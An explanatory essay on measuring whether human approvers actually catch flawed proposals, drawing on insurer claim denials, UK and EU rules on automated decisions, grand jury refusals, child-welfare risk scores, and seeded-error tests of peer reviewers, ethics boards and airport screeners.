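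At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors who denied claims were approving what a computer had proposed. The computer flagged claims for tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor signed off the denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. The high number of denials is therefore not evidence that the doctors were strict. Cigna said that the process covered routine, low-cost tests and sped up payment. A California law in force since 2025 requires a qualified clinician, not an algorithm, to make denials based on medical need.

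An overall override rate can hide differences in how carefully a reviewer checks different groups of cases. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies the "green" candidates, looks at some of the "amber" ones, and rejects the "red" ones after a glance. Suppose this manager has 200 green, 300 amber and 500 red candidates, and overrides the score for 30 green, 30 amber and no red ones. The overall override rate is 6%, which may look healthy, but the rate is zero for the red candidates, who make up half the total and whom the tool marked for rejection. An audit should therefore report a separate override rate for each score level.

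### A second reader who does not know the verdict

To find flawed proposals that were approved, someone has to judge approved proposals again. This second reader should not know the first decision, because it can influence theirs. Ghanem (2026) makes the same point about people who check a machine in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about AI systems that write and test software. A person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it and is more likely to miss the same problems.

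Even a reader who knows nothing of the first decision will overlook some of the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Ghanem takes the mathematics from a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for software faults. Applied to two readers, it gives

share that both miss = (first reader's miss rate × second reader's miss rate) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two find the same proposals difficult. Suppose half of all bad proposals have an obvious flaw, which each reader misses 10% of the time, and half have a subtle flaw, which each misses 70% of the time. Each reader then misses 40% overall. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 16%. In fact they both miss 1% of the obvious flaws and 49% of the subtle ones, an average of 25%, so the covariance is 9 points.

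In this example, the first reader misses 40 of every 100 bad proposals, and the second finds only 15 of those 40. An auditor who trusted the second reader would report less than half of the misses. A second reader with different training might find more. A second reader needs other records when the flaw isn't visible in the file, as with the facts the FBI left out of its surveillance applications.

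Second readers also raise false alarms, which matter more when bad approvals are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approved proposals are bad. If the second reader recognises half of the bad ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones, the audit produces 10 real misses and 49 false alarms. Counting all 59 disagreements as misses would nearly triple the true number of bad approvals, so someone else has to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which reader made which judgement.

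De Figueiredo and colleagues propose two kinds of random audit for Utah. In one, a second judge would watch a colleague make decisions for an hour. In the other, judges would review their past decisions with other judges, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Both might make judges more careful, which is the researchers' main aim. They are weaker as measurements, because a judge who is being watched will probably read more closely than usual, and a panel that knows the decision may be inclined to defend it.

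### What the law asks for

Law on automated decisions has to distinguish real review from token review, but it mostly does so without measuring how well people review. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the UK used to ban significant automated decisions with narrow exceptions, but rules in force since 5 February 2026 generally permit them, subject to safeguards. The rules still don't apply to a decision if a person was meaningfully involved in it.

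The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what that person should do and have. They should

- review the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome,
- have the authority and discretion to change it,
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and
- take into account the relevant information behind the decision.

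This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. The guidance went out for consultation in March and is not final. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Authority to change the outcome amounts to an effective veto. Training and information enable a reviewer to notice a bad decision, but the criteria don't test whether reviewers do. A manager could open every file, hold full authority, finish the training course and still have a catch rate of zero. Under the rule on spot checks, a second reader who samples 5% of decisions does not make human review of the other 95% meaningful, yet that reader's results would be better evidence about the main reviewer than any of the listed criteria.

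In practice, the regulator does look at how reviewers behave. It classed the manager's rejections of "red" candidates as solely automated, even though a person had clicked the button and had the power to decide otherwise. In 2019 it was already advising that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This advice is close to a rejection-rate audit and has the same problem, because a reviewer should routinely agree with an excellent system.

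The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the design of the system. Article 14, as Ghanem summarises it, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively and to intervene or halt it. It also requires that they be enabled to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a second reader, though "separately" leaves open whether the second person may know what the first one decided.

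Courts can ask what human reviewers did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court treated the review as little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the staff examined or what qualified them to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. The ruling put the burden of proof on the company, which makes good records valuable. The court was applying Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links to a later €825 million fine against Uber.

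*Data Subject Rights*, from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre (ADGM), recommends that firms monitor how often human reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. This is a sensible way to notice problems, but it becomes dangerous when a manager turns the rate into a target.

### Meeting a quota by refusing at random

Suppose a company requires its reviewers to reject 5% of proposals. Two reviewers each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad. The first reads the proposals, while the second rejects 50 at random.

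| | Reads the proposals | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| Bad proposals rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Good proposals rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 5% |
| Bad share of rejected proposals | 80% | 10% |
| Bad share of approved proposals | 6.3% | 10% |

Both reviewers would pass an audit that counts rejections. They would also pass a comparison with the known error rate, since a reviewer who rejects 5% of proposals could be catching up to half of the bad ones. Reviewers can easily fake review time by leaving each file open for a few minutes. Comparing reviewers no longer helps either, because the quota has pushed everyone's rejection rate towards 5% and removed the kind of variation that was informative in Utah.

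An auditor needs far fewer files to tell the two reviewers apart when reading rejections than when reading approvals. In a sample of 20 rejections, the auditor would expect to find 16 bad proposals from the first reviewer and 2 from the second. In a sample of 200 approvals, the auditor would expect about 13 bad proposals from the first reviewer and 20 from the second, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

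A reviewer who looks only at the signature line can pass the check on rejections as well. Suppose 50 of the 100 bad proposals lack a signature and the other 50 are signed but dangerous. The reviewer rejects only the 50 unsigned proposals, so every rejection is correct, but all 50 dangerous proposals are approved. Auditors will find them only by reading the approvals.

The auditor therefore needs both approved and rejected files, shuffled so that the second reader can't tell which is which. Because rejections are so few, the sample should include a larger share of them than of the approvals. The auditor should also compare rejected proposals with any later versions. If proposers can resubmit the same file and have it approved the next day, few people will complain about random refusals. An unchanged resubmission that succeeds is a warning sign, because at least one of the two decisions was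 wrong. Utah couldn't run this check on its warrants unless it stopped deleting the denied versions.

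## What happened when weaker proposals arrived

Auditors can't always get the files they need to estimate a catch rate. A sudden fall in the quality of proposals can supply some of the same information. Suppose the share of bad proposals rises from b₁ to b₂ while the approver works as before. Then

change in rejection rate = (b₂ − b₁) × (c − f)

If an approver catches 50% of bad proposals and rejects 1% of good ones, their rejection rate rises from 2% to about 11% when the share of bad proposals rises from 2% to 20%. A rubber-stamping approver rejects bad proposals at the same rate as good ones, so their rejection rate stays the same no matter how many proposals are bad.

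Researchers call such an event a natural experiment. The inference works only if the change is outside the approver's control and doesn't also alter the approver's standards. If the approver becomes stricter at the same time, the rejection rate can rise even if the proposals are no worse.

### Federal grand juries before 2025

The U.S. Constitution bars the federal government from trying someone for a felony unless a grand jury indicts them or they waive the requirement. A grand jury has 16 to 23 citizens, who meet in secret and usually hear only the prosecution's side. To indict, at least 12 must find probable cause. A refusal to indict is called a "no bill".

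Federal grand juries used to refuse to indict extremely rarely. According to Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries*, they declined to indict six people in fiscal 2016, the last year with published figures, and an average of 15 a year from 2007 to 2016. They indicted 55,227 people in 2016, so they refused about 1 in 9,000. If even 1 in 1,000 of the proposed indictments lacked probable cause, grand jurors caught at most 11% of those.

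The usual defence is that weak cases are screened out before review. Hockeimer and Gershel (2026), in *Grand Juries*, point out that federal prosecutors declined 22% to 26% of the cases referred to them in fiscal 2020 to 2023. Weak evidence wasn't the only reason, since under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should also decline cases without a substantial federal interest. But they should charge only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict, and a case that meets this test should easily meet the lower test of probable cause. As with the surveillance court, though, the approval rate doesn't show whether grand jurors would have refused weak cases.

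### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Trump administration sent National Guard troops to Washington and took control of the city's police. Jeanine Pirro, the city's chief federal prosecutor, had told her office to charge as heavily as possible. Grand jurors soon refused to indict a man who threw a sandwich at a federal officer. They also refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an officer while she filmed an immigration arrest.

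*Criminal Case Tracker* (Salky, 2026) lists 13 cases with known refusals from the administration's first year. Nine were in Washington, two in eastern Virginia and two in Chicago. Six involved alleged assaults on federal officers, and three involved ordinary charges of illegal gun possession. By July 2026, Just Security's *Zero Evidence* had counted at least 18 refusals, including one in February over six members of Congress who had told troops they could refuse illegal orders. No grand juror voted to indict them, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *No Grand Jurors Voted to Indict 6 Democratic Lawmakers* (2026).

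Two more refusals came in the last week of October. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) describes the case of Hutchinson, a former White House aide whom prosecutors wanted to charge over her testimony to Congress about the 2021 Capitol riot. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026) reports the case of a person accused of voting in two places.

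That makes at least 20 known refusals in 21 months, or about 11 a year. This isn't comparable with the older official average of 15, which covered the whole country, because it includes only refusals that became public. The official figure also counted only refusals after which prosecutors brought no charges, as Salky notes. It might have excluded Reid's case, since prosecutors went on to charge her with a misdemeanour.

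The concentration of refusals in Washington is better evidence of a change than the national total. At 15 refusals a year across 94 federal districts, an average district would see one about every six years. Washington had nine among cases filed between August and November 2025.

Grand juries in Los Angeles may have refused more indictments. Prosecutors there reportedly obtained only 7 indictments from at least 38 felony cases after protests in June 2025. Some of the other cases may never have reached a grand jury, and Salky found no court record confirming a refusal.

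Courts have begun to track refusals more closely. A federal rule already requires grand juries to notify a judge when they refuse to indict someone already charged, but the judge needn't publish the notice. In March 2026 Washington's chief judge extended the requirement to cases where the person has not been charged, after the failed attempt to indict the six lawmakers became known only through leaks. Chicago's federal court adopted a public notice rule in May, but only for cases where charges are already on file, according to Hoodline (2026). Massachusetts has also proposed a rule. In September CREW, a watchdog group, asked for a national rule and for anonymised totals from every district.

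A grand jury's refusal doesn't always stop a case, so the veto is weaker than it looks. A senior Justice Department official reportedly told prosecutors to "simply impanel new grand juries" after refusals (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025, *The Grand Jury Strikes Back*). If each grand jury independently has a 50% chance of refusing a bad case, the chance that three in a row refuse it is 12.5%. In Chicago, prosecutors indicted six protesters on the third presentation, after one refusal and one session that ended early. They dropped all the charges after a judge ordered the release of transcripts showing that the prosecutor had excused a dissenting juror.

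### Weaker cases or more suspicious jurors

The refusals have two main explanations. A public defender quoted in Newsday said that prosecutors were bringing "weak cases" and grand juries were "seeing through it", which would mean that b rose. Pirro blamed "a politicized jury", which would mean that jurors became more ready to reject. An invented example shows why a count of refusals can't establish which explanation is right.

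| | Before | Weaker cases | Stricter jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad cases (b) | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 14% | 14% | 51% |
| False-rejection rate (f) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Refusal rate | 0.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 59% | 97% | 18% |

Discrimination (d′) is about 2 in all three columns, and the refusal rate rises by the same amount whether the cases got weaker or the jurors got stricter. But nearly every refusal is correct under the first explanation, while most are mistakes under the second.

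Some of the evidence that cases were weaker comes from the prosecutors' own conduct. A magistrate judge in Washington found that they had moved to dismiss 20 of the 95 cases they charged by complaint over eight weeks, or 21%. In the previous ten years, they had dismissed fewer than 20 out of more than 4,000. Some of the recent dismissals followed grand jury refusals, so the counts of dismissals and refusals overlap. But jurors' opinions cannot explain two other examples. Just Security reports that Los Angeles prosecutors dropped at least eight felonies after immigration officers gave false or misleading testimony. In Virginia, prosecutors reportedly found too little evidence to charge New York's attorney general, Letitia James, before anyone asked a grand jury to indict her.

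Reid's case is the best evidence on the other side. Five days before prosecutors disclosed the third refusal to indict, a magistrate judge held a hearing and found probable cause. Grand jurors also refused to indict a woman whom prosecutors accused of posting a graphic threat to kill the president. CBS News reported that she had then called him a "terrorist" in an interview with the Secret Service. A defence lawyer said he had never seen so many potential trial jurors say they would struggle to believe federal agents, according to Raw Story's *Lawyers reveal Jeanine Pirro's chilling impact on D.C. prosecutions* (2026).

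Salky lists 13 trials for assaulting immigration agents, and juries acquitted the defendants in 10 of them. By comparison, about 12% of all federal trials ended in acquittal in the year to March 2025. These verdicts don't help much in judging whether the evidence was weak. Trial jurors come from the same communities as grand jurors, so distrust of federal agents would also produce acquittals.

The standard for a bad case also affects which refusals count as mistakes. The man with the sandwich admitted throwing it, so the grand jurors probably had little doubt about what he did. They may have thought it didn't deserve a felony charge. On a strict reading of probable cause, refusing to indict for that reason could be a false rejection. Zelinsky and Reiser would call such a refusal the grand jury's original purpose, and cite refusals in colonial America to indict critics of the Crown.

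The two explanations can also overlap, because an approver who learns that more proposals are bad should need less suspicion to reject one. Grand jurors often sit for months and hear many cases, so they could notice a decline in quality and become stricter. The jurors in Washington were also seeing soldiers on their own streets, which could have changed the jurors themselves. That would break the condition that the change should affect only the proposals.

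Several kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

- **Transcripts.** Experienced lawyers could act as second readers and judge which cases, refused or approved, had probable cause.
- **Refusal rates for cases whose quality did not change.** If grand jurors also began refusing routine fraud cases from the same career prosecutors as before, they have become stricter. The three gun cases might seem to show this, but Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia* includes 15 gun-possession cases among 35 dismissals, so those cases may have become weaker too.
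- **Vote counts.** The foreperson of a grand jury records how many jurors supported each indictment, and the court keeps the number secret. If votes on routine cases had slipped from 20 out of 20 to 14 out of 20, that would reveal growing suspicion even though every case still passed.

The evidence so far better supports weaker cases as the main cause, though grand jurors have probably also become more suspicious. Either way, they refuse some cases when they can see the problem themselves. That is evidence against the old joke that they would indict a ham sandwich, but it doesn't show what share of flawed cases they catch or whether they can detect flaws that a witness conceals. In Minnesota, prosecutors dropped one case after finding evidence inconsistent with the charges, and the authorities began investigating whether two immigration agents had lied to the grand jury.

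### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

An older case from child protection allows a closer comparison because researchers could later identify which proposals had been wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The tool used official records about the family to estimate the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. Call workers decided whether to send an investigator. If the score for removal risk was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

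Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model calculated certain scores from incorrect information. Most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the records and compared them with what workers had seen up to December 2017. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

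Workers used the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls. But they did not follow it blindly, and they handled the two kinds of error differently.

Workers largely compensated when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or offered services for more than half of the underestimated calls they looked into, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated about the same share of calls that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score they saw.

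Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those where the label was wrong. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat fewer than 34% of the correct ones. That implies a d′ of at least 0.24 for wrong labels, compared with roughly 0.8 for the underestimated scores of 11 to 15. These figures measure how well workers separated correct scores from incorrect ones, not how often they made the right decision, since a family with a correctly high score might not need an investigation that week.

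Workers could have produced these results without noticing any errors. They could still listen to the call and search the records themselves, and the faulty queries didn't affect those searches. A worker who formed their own view of a family would often agree with the correct score and disagree with the wrong one, even without looking at the display. This still counts as counterfactual sensitivity, but it depends on workers continuing to check for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well.

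### Later studies of people and risk scores

The Allegheny data are now about nine years old, and later research is mixed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which the same tool's recommendations were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams that could see the score carried out about as many investigations as teams that couldn't, but chose different families, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The teams did not follow the scores mechanically. The researchers estimate that the tool would probably have done worse on its own, but they could not test this directly because letting it decide alone was legally and practically impossible. The trial is stronger evidence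 than the glitch about whether such tools help, but weaker evidence about whether workers would resist a wrong score, because nobody introduced errors into the scores.

The result from immigration detention is less encouraging. In 2017 U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. If officers had been judging each person independently, they should have released about as many people as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice, so some officers may have recognised a bad recommendation without being able to stop it. Others may have taken the change as an instruction from above. Allegheny's workers had no such reason to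 go along with a wrong score, because the fault in their tool was an accident.

Research on judges doesn't settle the question either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies of AI and judicial decisions, cites several in which people often overrode recommendations. It also cites a review of 22 observational studies that rated the overall strength of its evidence as low.

### What natural experiments add and lack

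Planting errors, the main alternative, lets a researcher control which proposals are bad. But approvers may suspect a test, and some tests would be unethical, such as knowingly giving hotline staff a false score for a child in danger. The Allegheny workers were making real decisions about families and didn't know anyone would study them, so their behaviour is a better guide to ordinary practice.

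Nobody controls what changes in a natural experiment or which cases it affects. In Washington, the charging policy, the kinds of case and the public mood all changed within weeks. In Allegheny, the wrong scores went to families whose records happened to trigger the faulty queries, not to a random sample, and workers may have found such families easier or harder to judge than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues also could not vary the working conditions. They suspect that workers did well partly because the tool gave only a number without an explanation, which left them a reason to check the records. Testing that would require showing the same wrong score to some workers with an explanation and to others without one.

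## Seeded-error tests of reviewers

The most direct way to find out whether an approver would have rejected a bad proposal is to submit one containing a seeded error, which is a flaw that a tester plants deliberately. The tester already knows which proposals are bad, so nobody has to judge them afterwards or wait for a sudden fall in quality.

### How to run a test

1. Choose the flaw. It should be something the review exists to stop, and a competent approver should be able to notice it from the file or from records within reach.
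2. Plant it in a proposal that is otherwise sound, so that a rejection is probably a response to the flaw.
3. Include sound controls, which are proposals the tester has prepared in the same way but without a flaw. These give the false-rejection rate. Without them, an approver who refuses everything gets full marks.
4. Hide which is which, both from the approver and from whoever scores the answers.
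5. Record each decision and the reason for it. An approver who rejects a dangerous plan over a spelling mistake has not caught the danger.
6. Remove the planted proposal before it takes effect, even if the approver says yes.

Suppose an approver receives 40 flawed proposals and 40 sound controls, mixed in with ordinary work, and rejects 20 of the flawed ones and 2 of the controls. The catch rate is 50%, the false-rejection rate is 5%, and d′ is about 1.64. Any audit of ordinary decisions would take more work to produce these numbers.

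Choosing the flaws is difficult because ones that are too easy to find can make reviewers look nearly perfect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. General-purpose AI models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting sentences instead of altering them. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. In one paper, for instance, he had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures.

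*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more careful design. For each paper, the researchers made one clean copy and three copies with four planted errors each. The four errors were of different types, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. The researchers spread the twelve errors over three copies because real papers rarely contain that many. The clean copies show how often a reviewer objects when no error was planted, and the severity levels show how subtle an error can be before the reviewer misses it. The study tested AI reviewers, but the same design would work for people.

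### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software engineers have used planted errors since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed them as a way to estimate how many faults a program still contained. Suppose an engineer plants 20 errors in a program without telling the testers. The testers find 12 of them, along with 30 real errors. They have found 60% of the planted errors, so Mills assumed that they had also found about 60% of the real ones:

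real errors in total ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found) = 30 × 20/12 = 50

About 20 real errors therefore remain. This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, words this as the planted faults being representative of actual ones. If real errors are only half as easy to find, the testers have found 30% of them, and there are 100 in total. Even if the assumption holds exactly, chance leaves a wide range. Finding 12 out of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate from 36% to 81%, so the total number of real errors could be as low as 37 or as high as 83.

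The same idea repairs the main defect of approval rates, which is that one known number cannot determine three unknown ones. A seeded test supplies the catch rate c and the false-rejection rate f. The ordinary record supplies the rejection rate r, and the share of bad proposals follows:

b = (r − f) / (c − f)

If an approver rejects 4% of ordinary proposals, 50% of planted bad ones and 2% of sound controls, about 4.2% of the ordinary proposals she receives are bad, as are about 2.2% of those she approves. But if she catches real flaws only half as often as planted ones, 8.7% of the proposals are bad and so are 6.8% of her approvals, three times as high a share. A rubber-stamping approver rejects bad proposals and sound ones at the same rate, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

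Litvak suggests applying the estimate separately to each kind of error. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors of some kind, there are presumably ten times as many as they report. He adds that this does not work for kinds that no reviewer catches, because multiplying a count of zero gives no useful estimate.

### Manuscripts with planted errors

Medical journals have run some of the largest tests of human reviewers. In 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made any difference to the number of weaknesses they found, which averaged two. *The Peer Review Process* reports that none of the reviewers found more than five.

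A larger trial at the *BMJ* tested reviewer training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers received the papers one at a time over several months. Between the first and second papers, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received materials to study at home, and a third received no training.

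*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a later analysis of the same trial. On average, the 607 reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reviews this literature, puts the range across controlled trials at a quarter to a third.

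Reviewers recommended rejecting bad papers more often than these figures might suggest. Among those who went on to do at least two reviews, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, although they had missed most of its errors. One or two serious errors are enough to reject a manuscript, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had enough. The high rejection rate also depends on how many major errors each paper contained. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of finding each major error, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one of nine, but only a 29% chance of finding the error in a paper that has just one.

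Reviewers also varied more than luck would explain. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that in a test with nine planted errors, nearly 25% of reviewers found one or none, while the average was three. If every reviewer had the same one-in-three chance of finding each error, only about 14% would find so few. An editor cannot tell from the length of a report whether the reviewer was average or poor.

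None of the trial's three papers was sound, so there was no control, which matters most for the result on training. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors and 76% recommended rejection, while the home-study group found 3.14 and 92% recommended rejection. The workshop group was in between. Finding more errors suggests that training improved discrimination (d′), but trained reviewers may also have become readier to complain about everything, and a sound paper would have helped to show whether they had. By the third paper, the difference in errors found was no longer clear. In a review of ten studies, Cochrane concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

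### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

In the United States, researchers who want to test a medical device on people need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether the risks are reasonable. Some IRBs are private companies that charge for reviews. In 2007 a committee of the House of Representatives began investigating them. BioWorld reported that its subcommittee chairman, Bart Stupak, wanted to know "whether IRBs are rubber stamping research studies". The committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to find out.

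Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, reports that the investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device that surgeons would leave inside women after operations to help them heal. The device matched several of the regulator's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators forged a medical licence, used information from the internet to write a vague plan for testing the device on people, and sent the plan to three private boards. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* adds that they had based the device on a real one that the regulator had withdrawn from the market.

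One board approved the study unanimously after asking for a consent form in simpler language, and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the regulator had already cleared the device for sale, and nobody at the board checked the public database. The other two boards asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and a member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

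This test also had no sound submissions as controls, so the two strict boards might refuse everything. That is unlikely, because they asked for evidence that the device was safe, which was what the flawed submission lacked.

The New York Times reported that Coast IRB, the board that approved the planted study, had reviewed 356 proposals over five years and rejected one. Like the surveillance court's approval rate, that record alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The board's approval of the planted study is much stronger evidence. Suppose a careful board would have approved the study 10% of the time and a rubber-stamping board 99% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that Coast was a rubber stamp should become about 91% confident after learning of the approval. A similar calculation from the surveillance court's approval rate moved the figure from 50% to 52%.

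The test is much weaker evidence about ethics boards in general. One approval out of three is compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The investigators also chose the three boards because their initial paperwork was lighter than others'. A dishonest company would choose the same way, so the selection was realistic but not representative.

Results also depended on the type of flaw. Two of the three boards objected to the danger, but none questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career. The two that objected might have checked these later if the investigators had persisted. A board that is excellent at judging risk could still approve a fraud who had copied a competent plan.

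The investigators also tested the Department of Health and Human Services, with worse results. They set up a fake ethics board whose office was a mailbox and registered it with the department. Their fake device company then applied for the department's approval to seek federal research money, naming the fake board as its reviewer. The department approved the application, although the law required it to consider whether the board was adequate. Three employees were handling about 600 registrations and applications a month. Officials told the GAO that they did not check whether the information was true and would not consider it worthwhile even with more staff. An approval given without that check has no counterfactual sensitivity to false statements.

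### Airport screening

Airports use seeded errors every day. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The software notifies the screener that the threat was fictional, whether she reports or misses it. If she reports it, she examines the bag again without the added picture. The last step of the procedure is easy here because the threat never existed. Ordinary bags serve as sound controls, and each screener sees enough fictional threats over the months for a useful estimate.

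The software tests only whether the screener recognises a threat on a screen. It doesn't show whether a colleague would then find the object in the bag, or whether someone could carry it through under a coat. To test the whole checkpoint, governments send people through it with mock weapons and explosives.

In such tests by the US aviation regulator, screeners missed 13% of dangerous objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, the tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him by hand missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

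The tests became harder between 1978 and 2015, so the sevenfold rise in the failure rate does not mean that screeners became seven times worse. The GAO reported in 2000 that screeners did worse as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might try. The 2015 testers knew how checkpoints worked and were trying to beat them, which made them much harder to catch than a traveller who has forgotten a penknife in a bag. The 2015 figure is the relevant one for assessing the risk from terrorists, though 70 attempts by experts may overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

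### Are planted flaws like real ones?

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a test of Mills's assumption using 17 programs written independently to do the same job. The researchers produced 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each version ran before failing. Both the planted errors and the programs' own errors ranged from easy to very hard to find. The two groups were therefore roughly comparable, but errors of the same type were not equally difficult. In a few cases, a planted error accidentally corrected a real one.

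How the tester makes the errors also matters. Engineers can plant them by hand, or software can make small random changes to a program. On the data then available, Andrews found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* that the automatic changes behaved much like real faults, while errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But Litvak's first handmade errors were too easy, so a tester can't assume in advance whether handmade errors will be harder or easier to detect than real ones.

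A partial remedy is to take flaws from real failures, as the GAO did when it copied a withdrawn product. A company could plant the mistakes that caused its last ten losses. This keeps the flaws realistic, but it favours flaws that somebody eventually noticed, which are probably easier to find than those nobody has noticed.

Some results are informative even if the planted flaws are unrepresentative. An approver who misses flaws that are easier than real ones will miss real ones too, and one who catches harder flaws will probably do at least as well on real ones of the same kind. High scores on easy flaws and low scores on very hard ones mean little, so it helps to plant flaws across a range of difficulty and report each level separately.

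### Rare flaws

Bad proposals are rare in most offices, and people miss rare things more often than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

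Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changed people's readiness to say that a target was there, while d′ stayed about the same. This need not be carelessness. In signal detection theory, the approver with the lowest expected cost sets the criterion at

criterion = ln[ ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a missed flaw) ] / d′

If an approver has a d′ of 2 and missing a flaw is as harmful as a wrong rejection, her best criterion depends on how many proposals are bad. When half are bad, it is 0, and she catches 84% of them. When 1% are bad, it is 2.3, and she catches only about 10%, but rejecting more would do more harm than good. If a missed flaw is instead 99 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the best criterion is 0 even when only 1% are bad. The rarity of bad proposals therefore doesn't justify a low catch rate when a missed flaw would be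 disastrous.

A test in which half the proposals are bad will overstate how well an approver performs in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured the size of this effect in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and they missed 12%. This is close to a model seeded test because the flaws were real, the controls were sound, and the comparison isolated the effect of rarity.

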